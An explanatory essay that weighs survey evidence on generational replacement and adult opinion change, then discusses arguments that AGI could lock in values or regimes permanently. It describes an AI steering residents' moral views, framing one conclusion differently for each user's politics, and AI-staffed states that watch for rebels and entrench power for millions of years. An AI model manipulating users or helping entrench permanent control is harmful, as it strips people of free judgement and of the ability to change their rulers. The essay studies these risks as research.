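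Checking the AI would also lose most of its value. A newcomer could still test the AI's factual claims about how frail parents fare. But if the AI tells her only that most residents affirm the duty, she can ask around and confirm this, yet still have no evidence about what she owes her parents.

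## How much generational replacement changes values in real societies

Models of lock-in differ in whether adults change their views, as well as in how they treat newcomers. People in DeGroot's model revise their opinions in every round, while in the version of the town where newcomers ask the AI, residents keep their views for life. An AI could convert a society within a few years if real adults resemble the people in DeGroot's model, but the change would have to wait for the next generation if they resemble the residents. Sociologists have asked adults the same questions for half a century, and the answers are evidence of which assumption is closer to the truth.

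### Splitting a change in two

Suppose 800 of the town's 1,000 residents affirm the duty in one survey and 680 do so 20 years later. Between the surveys, 300 residents died and 300 newcomers replaced them. Of those who died, 240 affirmed the duty, compared with 160 of the newcomers, which accounts for 80 of the 120-person decline. The other 40 come from the 700 people who lived through both surveys, among whom the number affirming the duty fell from 560 to 520. Cohort replacement therefore produced two thirds of the change, with the rest due to people changing their minds.

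Most surveys interview different people each time, so researchers follow birth cohorts instead of individuals. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) uses a method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. The method estimates how much a view changes with each survey year among people born at the same time, then multiplies this by the length of the period to get the change within cohorts. It also estimates how much the view differs with each later year of birth, then multiplies this by the rise in the population's average birth year to get the change from replacement.

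This split can mislead, because people's views may also change because they get older. A person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so any two of these determine the third. Vaisey (2023) writes in *Cohorts and Cultural Change* that there are three effects to estimate but only two real variables. Suppose affirmation in the town falls by 0.3 points a year within each cohort and is 0.2 points lower for each later year of birth. If the mix of ages stays the same, the town's average falls by 0.5 points a year. At least three explanations fit these figures equally well.

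| Explanation | Effect of getting a year older | Effect of a calendar year | Effect of being born a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age makes no difference | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Cohorts do not differ | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The times make no difference | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

Replacement accounts for two fifths of the fall in the first row, none of it in the second and all of it in the third. More surveys of the same kind would not show which row is right, because the predicted answers are the same in every row for every year. Researchers have to choose between the rows on other grounds, and they often assume that age has little effect.

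That assumption isn't always safe. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a large study that found predictable shifts in people's values over their lives. *Rising Educational Divides in Attitudes* (Kratz, 2025) shows that attitudes can polarize both from one cohort to the next and as people age, and that the polarization between cohorts can hide the polarization with age.

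### Fifty years of American answers

The General Social Survey has interviewed samples of American adults since 1972. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, analysed 283 of its measures, including newspaper reading and opinions on free speech. For 195 of them (69 per cent), differences between cohorts were larger than changes within cohorts. Hout grouped birth years into as many cohorts as there were surveys, because using more cohorts could have made cohort differences look more important than they were.

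Both kinds of change were more often liberal than conservative. People born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60 per cent of the measures and more conservative on 5 per cent. Within cohorts, 48 per cent of the measures moved in a liberal direction and 11 per cent in a conservative one.

Hout left age out of the main analysis and looked for its effects in how cohorts diverged over time. He found signs of age effects in only 25 measures, such as retirement and marriage. But this check can detect only uneven effects of age, so it would miss steady drifts over people's lives like those in the table.

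Americans' views on premarital sex have changed almost entirely through cohort replacement. In the early 1970s, 62 per cent of Americans born before 1915 thought it was always wrong, while 51 per cent of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Neither group's views changed much afterwards. Downey (2026) found a similar pattern in views on whether people have a right to end their own lives. Most changes since 1990 were small once he removed the effect of generational replacement.

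Replacement changes a society's values only while newcomers differ from the people they replace. Each cohort up to the one born in 1966 was more likely than the last to reject the idea that men should be breadwinners, but Hout found that people born over the next 30 years held very similar views to one another. Once the older cohorts have died, replacement will stop changing the society's views on this question unless newcomers start to differ again. Newcomers may also hold more traditional views than the people they replace. According to Good Authority's *Young Republicans are becoming more conservative*, support for traditional gender roles is rising again in the United States, led by younger Republicans.

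### Do adults change their minds for good?

Comparing cohorts can't show what happens to individuals, because equal numbers of people moving in opposite directions leave the average unchanged. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used General Social Survey data from adults interviewed three times over four years to test two models of how people answer. In the active updating model, people adjust their last answer in light of experience, so changes tend to last. In the settled dispositions model, each person's answers vary around a stable tendency.

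Suppose Ana rates the duty at 90 in her first interview and 60 in her second. If she has updated her view, the best guess for the third interview is 60. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally informative and the best guess is their average, 75. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much better the second answer predicted the third than the first answer did. For 75 of 183 questions, they found no evidence that the second answer was a better predictor.

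Even where people did update, few changed for good. Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would still have given their new answer in the third interview by chance. The actual number was 147, so Kiley and Vaisey counted about 18 lasting changes, less than 1 per cent of the sample. That is probably too low, since some of the 129 could also have changed for good. The total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had kept their new answer by chance, but 37 people are still only 1.6 per cent of the sample.

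Kiley and Vaisey counted lasting changes among fewer than 1 per cent of adults on most questions, and among no more than 5 per cent on any question. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people. On a few subjects, such as whether most people can be trusted, signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

One exception, very close to the town's own question, is whether ageing parents should live with their children. Older respondents showed more sign of updating on this than younger ones. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear view on some subjects until life forces them to. A resident may hardly think about this duty at 25, but have to at 55 when their mother can no longer manage the stairs. AI advice on the subject might therefore have a more lasting influence on older residents than on younger ones.

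Other researchers have found more change over longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six long-running surveys and 428 measures, and found that adults do change in lasting ways, but that these changes are smaller than the differences between people. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues attribute the disagreement to researchers comparing rival models, which tests whether people change but not how much. Across 610 measures in five countries, they found that change was common but explained only a small share of the lasting differences in people's answers. If two neighbours start adult life 50 points apart on the duty and each drifts by 10 points over the next 40 years, their starting points still explain most of the difference between them.

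Kiley and Vaisey's method also misses change that everybody shares. If everybody moves the same distance in the same direction, the method treats the shift as part of the background and doesn't count it as updating. A shared AI that nudged every adult the same way would produce this kind of shift. The method may have missed one in opinion on marijuana. Support for legalization rose from 17 per cent in 1987 to 67 per cent in 2018. Kiley and Vaisey found little updating on the question and concluded that cohort replacement had driven the change, but Hout found that change within cohorts was about as large as the differences between them.

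### How the young settle

If people's dispositions settle, there must be an earlier period in which they are still open to change. Keskintürk (2026), in *Generational Imprinting*, studied this period using surveys of more than 300,000 White Americans, comparing attitudes to the police before and after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the protests that followed. Attitudes became more unfavourable by 0.36 standard deviations among people aged 18 to 24, by half as much among those aged 25 to 34, and by only 0.05 among those aged 50 and over.

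Young Democrats and Independents kept their more negative views of the police for at least six months in the main survey, and for up to four years in a smaller survey that followed the same people over time. Young Republicans also turned against the police at first, but soon returned to their earlier view. Keskintürk argues that people accept interpretations that fit their existing political identity, and that young people keep these interpretations because they have fewer older ideas competing with them.

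If young people treat an AI's answers in the same way, giving everyone the same answer could divide a cohort instead of uniting it. This protection would be weaker on questions where political parties have no position. An AI could also weaken it by presenting the same conclusion to each user in terms that suited their politics.

### A change that didn't wait for funerals

Views on same-sex relationships changed too fast for replacement to be the main cause. The share of American adults who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 13.6 per cent in 1990 and 58.3 per cent in 2018. The table shows how Kranjac and Wagmiller divide the change, in percentage points.

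| Period | Change within cohorts | Change from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| Whole period | +27.2 | +17.4 |

(Their text gives the total rise as 37.0 points, but this is the percentage of the rise that came from replacement. Their other figures imply a total of about 47 points.)

In the first period, average opinion hardly moved. More accepting newcomers were replacing less accepting elders, but people already in the population were becoming less accepting at almost the same rate. From the average alone, opinion could have looked locked in. After 1991, both replacement and changes within cohorts raised acceptance, and from 2002 to 2018 changes within cohorts made up 79 per cent of the rise in acceptance.

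Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest several causes, including a public debate that moved from religion to civil rights, new marriage laws, and more people knowing someone who was openly gay. They can't separate the effects of these causes. But Kiley and Vaisey's interviews confirm that individuals changed their minds, since answers to all six of their questions on gay rights showed lasting change. Adults can evidently change their views on a moral question when the law, political leaders and their own acquaintances all influence them in the same direction. It is unclear whether daily advice from an AI would have a similar effect, or whether most adults would dismiss it as they do other influences.

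*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* covers 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Replacement accounted for more of the change in opinion on topics people found hard to discuss, perhaps because they seldom heard an argument that could change their minds. Some people find it easier to confide in an AI than in friends or relatives, so AI might change adults' views on the subjects where those views have been most settled, for better or worse.

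Kranjac and Wagmiller also found that the contribution of replacement fell by 46 per cent when they adjusted for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, politics and other characteristics. Newer cohorts were more accepting partly because they differed in these ways, so their values depended on schools and churches as well as on which elders they copied.

### Novelists and star scientists

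Generational replacement shows up in what people write as well as in what they tell survey interviewers. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) examined 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. An author's year of birth better explained 54.7 per cent of the variation that time could explain, and a book's year of publication better explained the rest. Writers changed over their careers, but much more slowly as they aged. This is modest support for settled dispositions, because the split is nearly even and literary habits aren't moral values.

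In science, a single death can matter more than one person's share of the population would suggest. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied fields in the life sciences after a leading researcher died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while other researchers published more. These outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 452 deaths, outsiders' papers increased by 8.6 per cent on average.

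The outsiders need not have been young, and many could have entered earlier. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader, and the field's intellectual and social barriers also kept them out. The copying models leave out this effect, because in them a resident's death removes only one of 1,000 equally influential people. When one person has much more influence than others, their departure can let in views that were already available outside. In a town that consults a shared AI, the AI has the most influence, and replacing it lets in outside views only if its successor has learned something different.

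### How long a closed model is a fair approximation

If adult life runs from 18 to about 80, it lasts about 62 years, so in a population of constant size about 1.6 per cent of adults are newcomers each year, slightly less than the town's 2 per cent. The simplest models remove people at random, but most real people die old, and over long periods this makes a large difference.

| Years | Original adults left if deaths are random | Original adults left if everyone dies at 80 |
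|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 20 | 72 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 30 | 61 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 50 | 44 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 62 | 36 per cent | 0 per cent |

Hout points out that people who were 18 at the first General Social Survey in 1972 were 64 in 2018, so every adult under 64 had come of age since the surveys began. If everyone died at 80, only 26 per cent of adults would have been left from 1972, compared with 47 per cent if deaths were random.

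A closed model therefore omits about a sixth of the adult population after ten years and half or more after 31 to 43 years, depending on which column is more accurate. That is usually acceptable for a prediction about the next few AI models, because even ten model lifetimes, at about 13 months each, take less than 11 years. It is much less acceptable for Tomašev and colleagues' run of 10,000 steps. If a step is a day, between 36 and 44 per cent of adults would be newcomers by the end. If a step is a week, the whole population would have turned over about three times.

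Turnover also limits how fast generational replacement can change a society's average view. *Generations and political change* (2025) repeats a comparison of replacement to a diesel engine, which is slow to get going. If every newcomer held one view and everyone who died held the other, the average would move by only 1.6 points a year. Acceptance of same-sex relationships rose by 1.9 points a year after 2004, so replacement alone could not have produced that rise.

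### How fast could an AI convert adults?

To apply these rates to the town, suppose turnover is 1.6 per cent, 40 per cent of residents doubt the duty, a shared AI supports it, and every newcomer accepts the AI's answer. The table shows how long the share of doubters takes to halve, depending on how many of the remaining doubters the AI wins over each year.

| Doubters the AI wins over each year | Years until 20 per cent doubt the duty |
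|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| 1.25 per cent | 24 |
| 2.5 per cent | 17 |
| 10 per cent | 6 |

The second row assumes that 1 per cent of all adults permanently change their minds every two years, which is roughly what Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest, and that they all move towards the AI's view. In the first year, 5 of the town's 400 doubters change their minds, while newcomers replace about 6 others who die. People also change their minds in the opposite direction, so the true figure would probably lie between the first two rows. The third row matches the shift in views on same-sex relationships from 2002 to 2018, when a net 2 to 3 per cent of those who did not yet accept them came to do so each year.

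A model in which adults continually revise their views can easily assume something like the last row. It would then predict that conversion takes years, when it more likely takes decades. Friedkin and Johnsen's model is closer to settled dispositions, because its stubborn members keep returning to their first opinion. But if adults are that stubborn, a closed population can't reach agreement at all, and change comes mainly through newcomers.

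Newcomers also stay open to new views for longer than most copying models assume, since in those models a newcomer adopts a view once, on arrival. If people stay open from 18 to 30, they live through ten to twelve AI model lifetimes before their views settle, so a bias in one AI model would have limited influence unless its successors shared it. About a fifth of adults would be in this age range at any time.

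All of these figures describe people who grew up without capable AI. The fiction sample ends in 1999, Kiley and Vaisey's interviews in 2014 and Hout's surveys in 2018. Even 18-year-olds in 2026 were about 14 when ChatGPT appeared. Adults' views may have been stable partly because their friends, work and news sources changed little after 30, and a persuasive AI that they consult every day could change that. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes were more likely to last when something outside the person supported them, such as church membership. An AI that remembers what its user said last year might provide such support for either a new view or the old one.

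The first people born after ChatGPT's release will turn 18 at the end of 2040. Researchers will have to keep interviewing them well into the 2050s to learn whether their values settle as their grandparents' did.

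## What happens if turnover slows or stops

Closed models describe several generations badly because people die and newcomers replace them. Some writers argue that advanced AI could turn an open population into a closed one. The most detailed version of this argument is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first wrote in 2022. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

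Some writers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make permanent rule possible despite human mortality. Regimes and creeds have lost their hold partly because rulers and followers died and their successors wanted something else. AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would not age, and its owners could copy it exactly. It could also staff a government, a police force and an army, so power would never have to pass to anyone with different values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

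Finnveden and colleagues mainly claim that such a regime is feasible and say little about how likely it is. Even the feasibility claim depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

### How much succession explains

The evidence on rulers is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because the average gain would be four years if nine dictators in ten fell to coups and wars as before and the tenth ruled for 40 years longer. Ending ageing would then matter mainly for the few regimes that had survived every other threat.

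Creeds depend less on any one life. MacAskill discusses Confucianism, which gained power at the Chinese court in the first century BC and became the philosophy of public life and government. The World Values Survey still finds that people in countries with a Confucian heritage give similar answers, though he calls this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. He left other research on the persistence of values out of the book because critics had questioned its methods and a review he commissioned did not reassure him. If a creed can last through dozens of generations, its followers' deaths do little to end it.

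But each of those generations had to interpret the creed for itself. A stored AI, unlike a text, could answer questions that the creed's writers never considered. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. AI would therefore make the most difference where applying a creed used to depend on newcomers' judgement.

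### Keeping a copy and keeping a value

Exact storage is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, independently of the others. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of error falls to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100,000. Keeping copies on different continents also protects against fires and earthquakes. In a transmission chain, by contrast, each handover loses some of the founder's influence.

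Storing an AI's values is easier than keeping them unchanged while the AI acts on them. An AI that runs an institution has to learn about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this learning might shift its values if they are tied to its habits of thought, as people's values are. They also accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the intended values, although they expect a solution given enough time and effort.

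Their main safeguard is to restart the original AI whenever a hard question comes up. Suppose the town stores an AI that has learned the residents' present view of the duty to take in a frail parent. A century later, robots run excellent nursing homes, and a daughter asks whether she must take in her frail father, who would be safer in one. The operators start ten fresh copies of the AI and give each the facts of the new situation in a different order. If all ten agree, the town accepts their answer. If they split five to five, the stored view doesn't settle the question, and whoever breaks the tie is making a new decision.

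A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such questions by banning the nursing homes. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could even halt all technological and philosophical progress. That would make its values easier to preserve but leave it weaker than any rival that kept developing.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality produces stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. This is weak evidence against AI lock-in, because people staff those organizations, and the lock-in argument is about what happens when they no longer do. His example of software is better evidence. Software doesn't age either, but it decays as the systems around it change, and its developers keep altering it. AI models are already replaced much faster than people. An AI would keep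 its values for centuries only if somebody powerful wanted it to and could prevent others from replacing it.

### Whether outside shocks still get in

Many regimes ended for reasons unrelated to succession. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. New technology can also spread rival ideas, as the printing press spread Protestant ideas.

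Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could prevent such shocks. It could store what it needed in many places and use loyal AI systems to watch for rebels. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Without that dominance, outsiders could destroy the institution however well it preserved its values.

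Hanson regards this as the weakest point in MacAskill's account. He argues that undying rulers could compete with one another, and he sees only one scenario in the book that might produce a single winner, in which one AI rapidly outgrows everything else. He considers that scenario unlikely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that countries could instead bind themselves with treaties that AI enforces, or that technology could make defence so much easier than attack that no country could overturn another's regime.

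MacAskill also argues there that a government needn't secure permanent power all at once. It might secure ten years of power, use them to secure another 20, use those to secure 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 95 per cent chance of success, the government has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 stages, which would take more than ten million years. If each stage has an 80 per cent chance, the overall chance falls to about 1 per cent. The idea works if the government can make each period twice as long as the last at little risk, and no historical regime shows that this is possible.

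Turnover also affects how much a shock changes a population's values. According to MacAskill's notes, Buddhism began to fade in Afghanistan after the Muslim conquest in the seventh century, but Islam became dominant in the main cities only around 900, and some remote regions kept their older religions until the nineteenth century. Conquerors may find it easier to change what newcomers learn than what adults believe. If nobody died, a shock would have to change the minds of the people already there.

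### Three ways for turnover to fall

Turnover could fall because people live longer or have fewer children, or because whoever makes the decisions never dies. The table shows how long newcomers would take to make up half the town under different assumptions about births and deaths.

| Change in the town | Years until newcomers are half the town | Town's size by then |
|---|---|---|
| None: 20 deaths and 20 arrivals a year | 34 | 1,000 |
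| Half as many arrivals, same death rate | 54 | 667 |
| Nobody dies, 20 arrivals a year | 50 | 2,000 |
| Lives ten times as long, 2 arrivals a year | 346 | 1,000 |
| Nobody dies, 2 arrivals a year | 500 | 2,000 |
| Nobody dies and nobody arrives | Never | 1,000 |

Ending death would not close the town by itself. If arrivals continued at the present rate, newcomers would make up half of the town after 50 years, only 16 years later than if deaths continued. But the town would keep growing, so each year's newcomers would be a smaller share of it. The bioethicist Christopher Gyngell and a co-author argue in The Conversation that societies with very long lives would have to cut births to avoid overpopulation, and that this would drastically slow generational turnover. Longer lives and fewer births together could make a population resemble the closed models.

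The effect is different if only a decision-maker stops dying and everyone else keeps dying at the usual rate. Suppose a fifth of the town's newcomers adopt the mayor's view of the duty, and the rest each copy a random resident. If the town picks a new mayor at random every ten years, some mayors support the duty and others don't, so on average their influence cancels out. If one mayor stays in office forever and always supports the duty, the doubters gradually die out, as they do when a fifth of newcomers follow a shared AI. Whether the mayor is a machine or a person who doesn't age, the town could restore turnover in the office by limiting the mayor's term.

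Turnover could also continue at full speed without bringing in new values. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. The population would then come to reflect its newcomers' leanings, as in the simplest transmission chains, and faster turnover would only speed up the change. He worries that moral progress may need newcomers whose makers have not chosen their moral views in advance.

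### Would longer lives slow moral change?

Bioethicists were debating slower turnover before most of this work on AI appeared. Gyngell (2015) argues in *The ethics of human life extension* that radically longer lives could make humanity less able to adapt, biologically and culturally, and that this may impede moral progress. According to Santa Clara University's ethics page on radical life extension, slavery and votes for women might still be unsettled questions if people born 500 or 1,000 years ago were still alive. The page calls slower turnover inherently conservative, which suits people who are content and hurts those who need change.

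The survey evidence partly supports this concern. Adults seldom change their minds permanently, though views on same-sex relationships were an exception. Laws, movements and new acquaintances could still change a long-lived society, but probably more slowly on subjects where change has depended on younger generations replacing older ones.

Modest life extension would make little difference. If adults lived to 100 instead of 80 and the population stayed constant, turnover would fall from about 1.6 to 1.2 per cent a year. If they lived to 1,000, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Better health might also keep people's minds flexible for longer. But even if a treatment restored a 300-year-old's brain, any new idea would still have to compete with three centuries of older ones, unless the treatment also removed memories.

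Supporters of longer lives reply that turnover does not guarantee progress. *Increased Longevity and Cultural Stagnation*, an article on a longevity advocacy site, says that new generations may not produce a forward-looking majority, and that denying people treatment is a poor way to make room for new ideas. Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, also do not find the worry about stagnation decisive. They expect treatments to improve gradually, which would give societies time to adapt, and argue that the health of people alive now should come before the interests of people who might exist later.

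That is a strong reason not to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that moral change would continue at the same pace. A slowdown would hurt people alive now as well as future people. If the people who uphold the town's customs live for another 200 years, a woman whom those customs treat unfairly today may have to live under them for just as long. Term limits, retirement ages and other ways of sharing power could help her without shortening anyone's life.

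### When newcomers lose something worth keeping

Turnover can remove good values as well as bad ones. When newcomers copy a random resident, a humane view is as likely to die out as a cruel one with the same number of supporters. Finnveden and colleagues accept that liberal democracy or basic human rights may need some degree of lock-in to survive.

Hanson has a broader worry, which he calls cultural drift. As *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs it, competition between cultures used to matter more than change within them. Cultures with harmful habits failed, and others replaced them. In the last few centuries, the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war now eliminate fewer of them. Values keep changing within the cultures that remain, but selection against changes that make a society worse at sustaining itself is now much weaker.

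Hanson thinks young people drive much of this change. Older people have built up more skills, wealth and allies under existing arrangements, so the young gain when norms and institutions change. On this account, newcomers may favour a new value because it improves their position, whether or not it is better for society. Hanson warns that civilizations may keep falling and rising unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation".

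If Hanson is right, slower turnover might protect a society from harmful drift. But he also observes that values now change unusually fast even though there are far more old people per young person than in past eras, so fewer births evidently don't ensure stability. His account of the young doesn't fit every case, since young Republicans in the United States have recently led a return to more traditional views of gender. A culture that outlasts its rivals also isn't necessarily better. Slave-owning societies lasted for thousands of years, and MacAskill makes the same point about societies that grow faster or have more children.

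Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except a few it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, the town could permanently forbid leaving frail parents without care but let residents vote every ten years on who should provide it. MacAskill also favours locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect open debate would also be strong enough to end it. The risk would be greater if the AI that enforced the town's rule also taught newcomers what to think of it, because they could then vote freely every ten years and still make the same choice.
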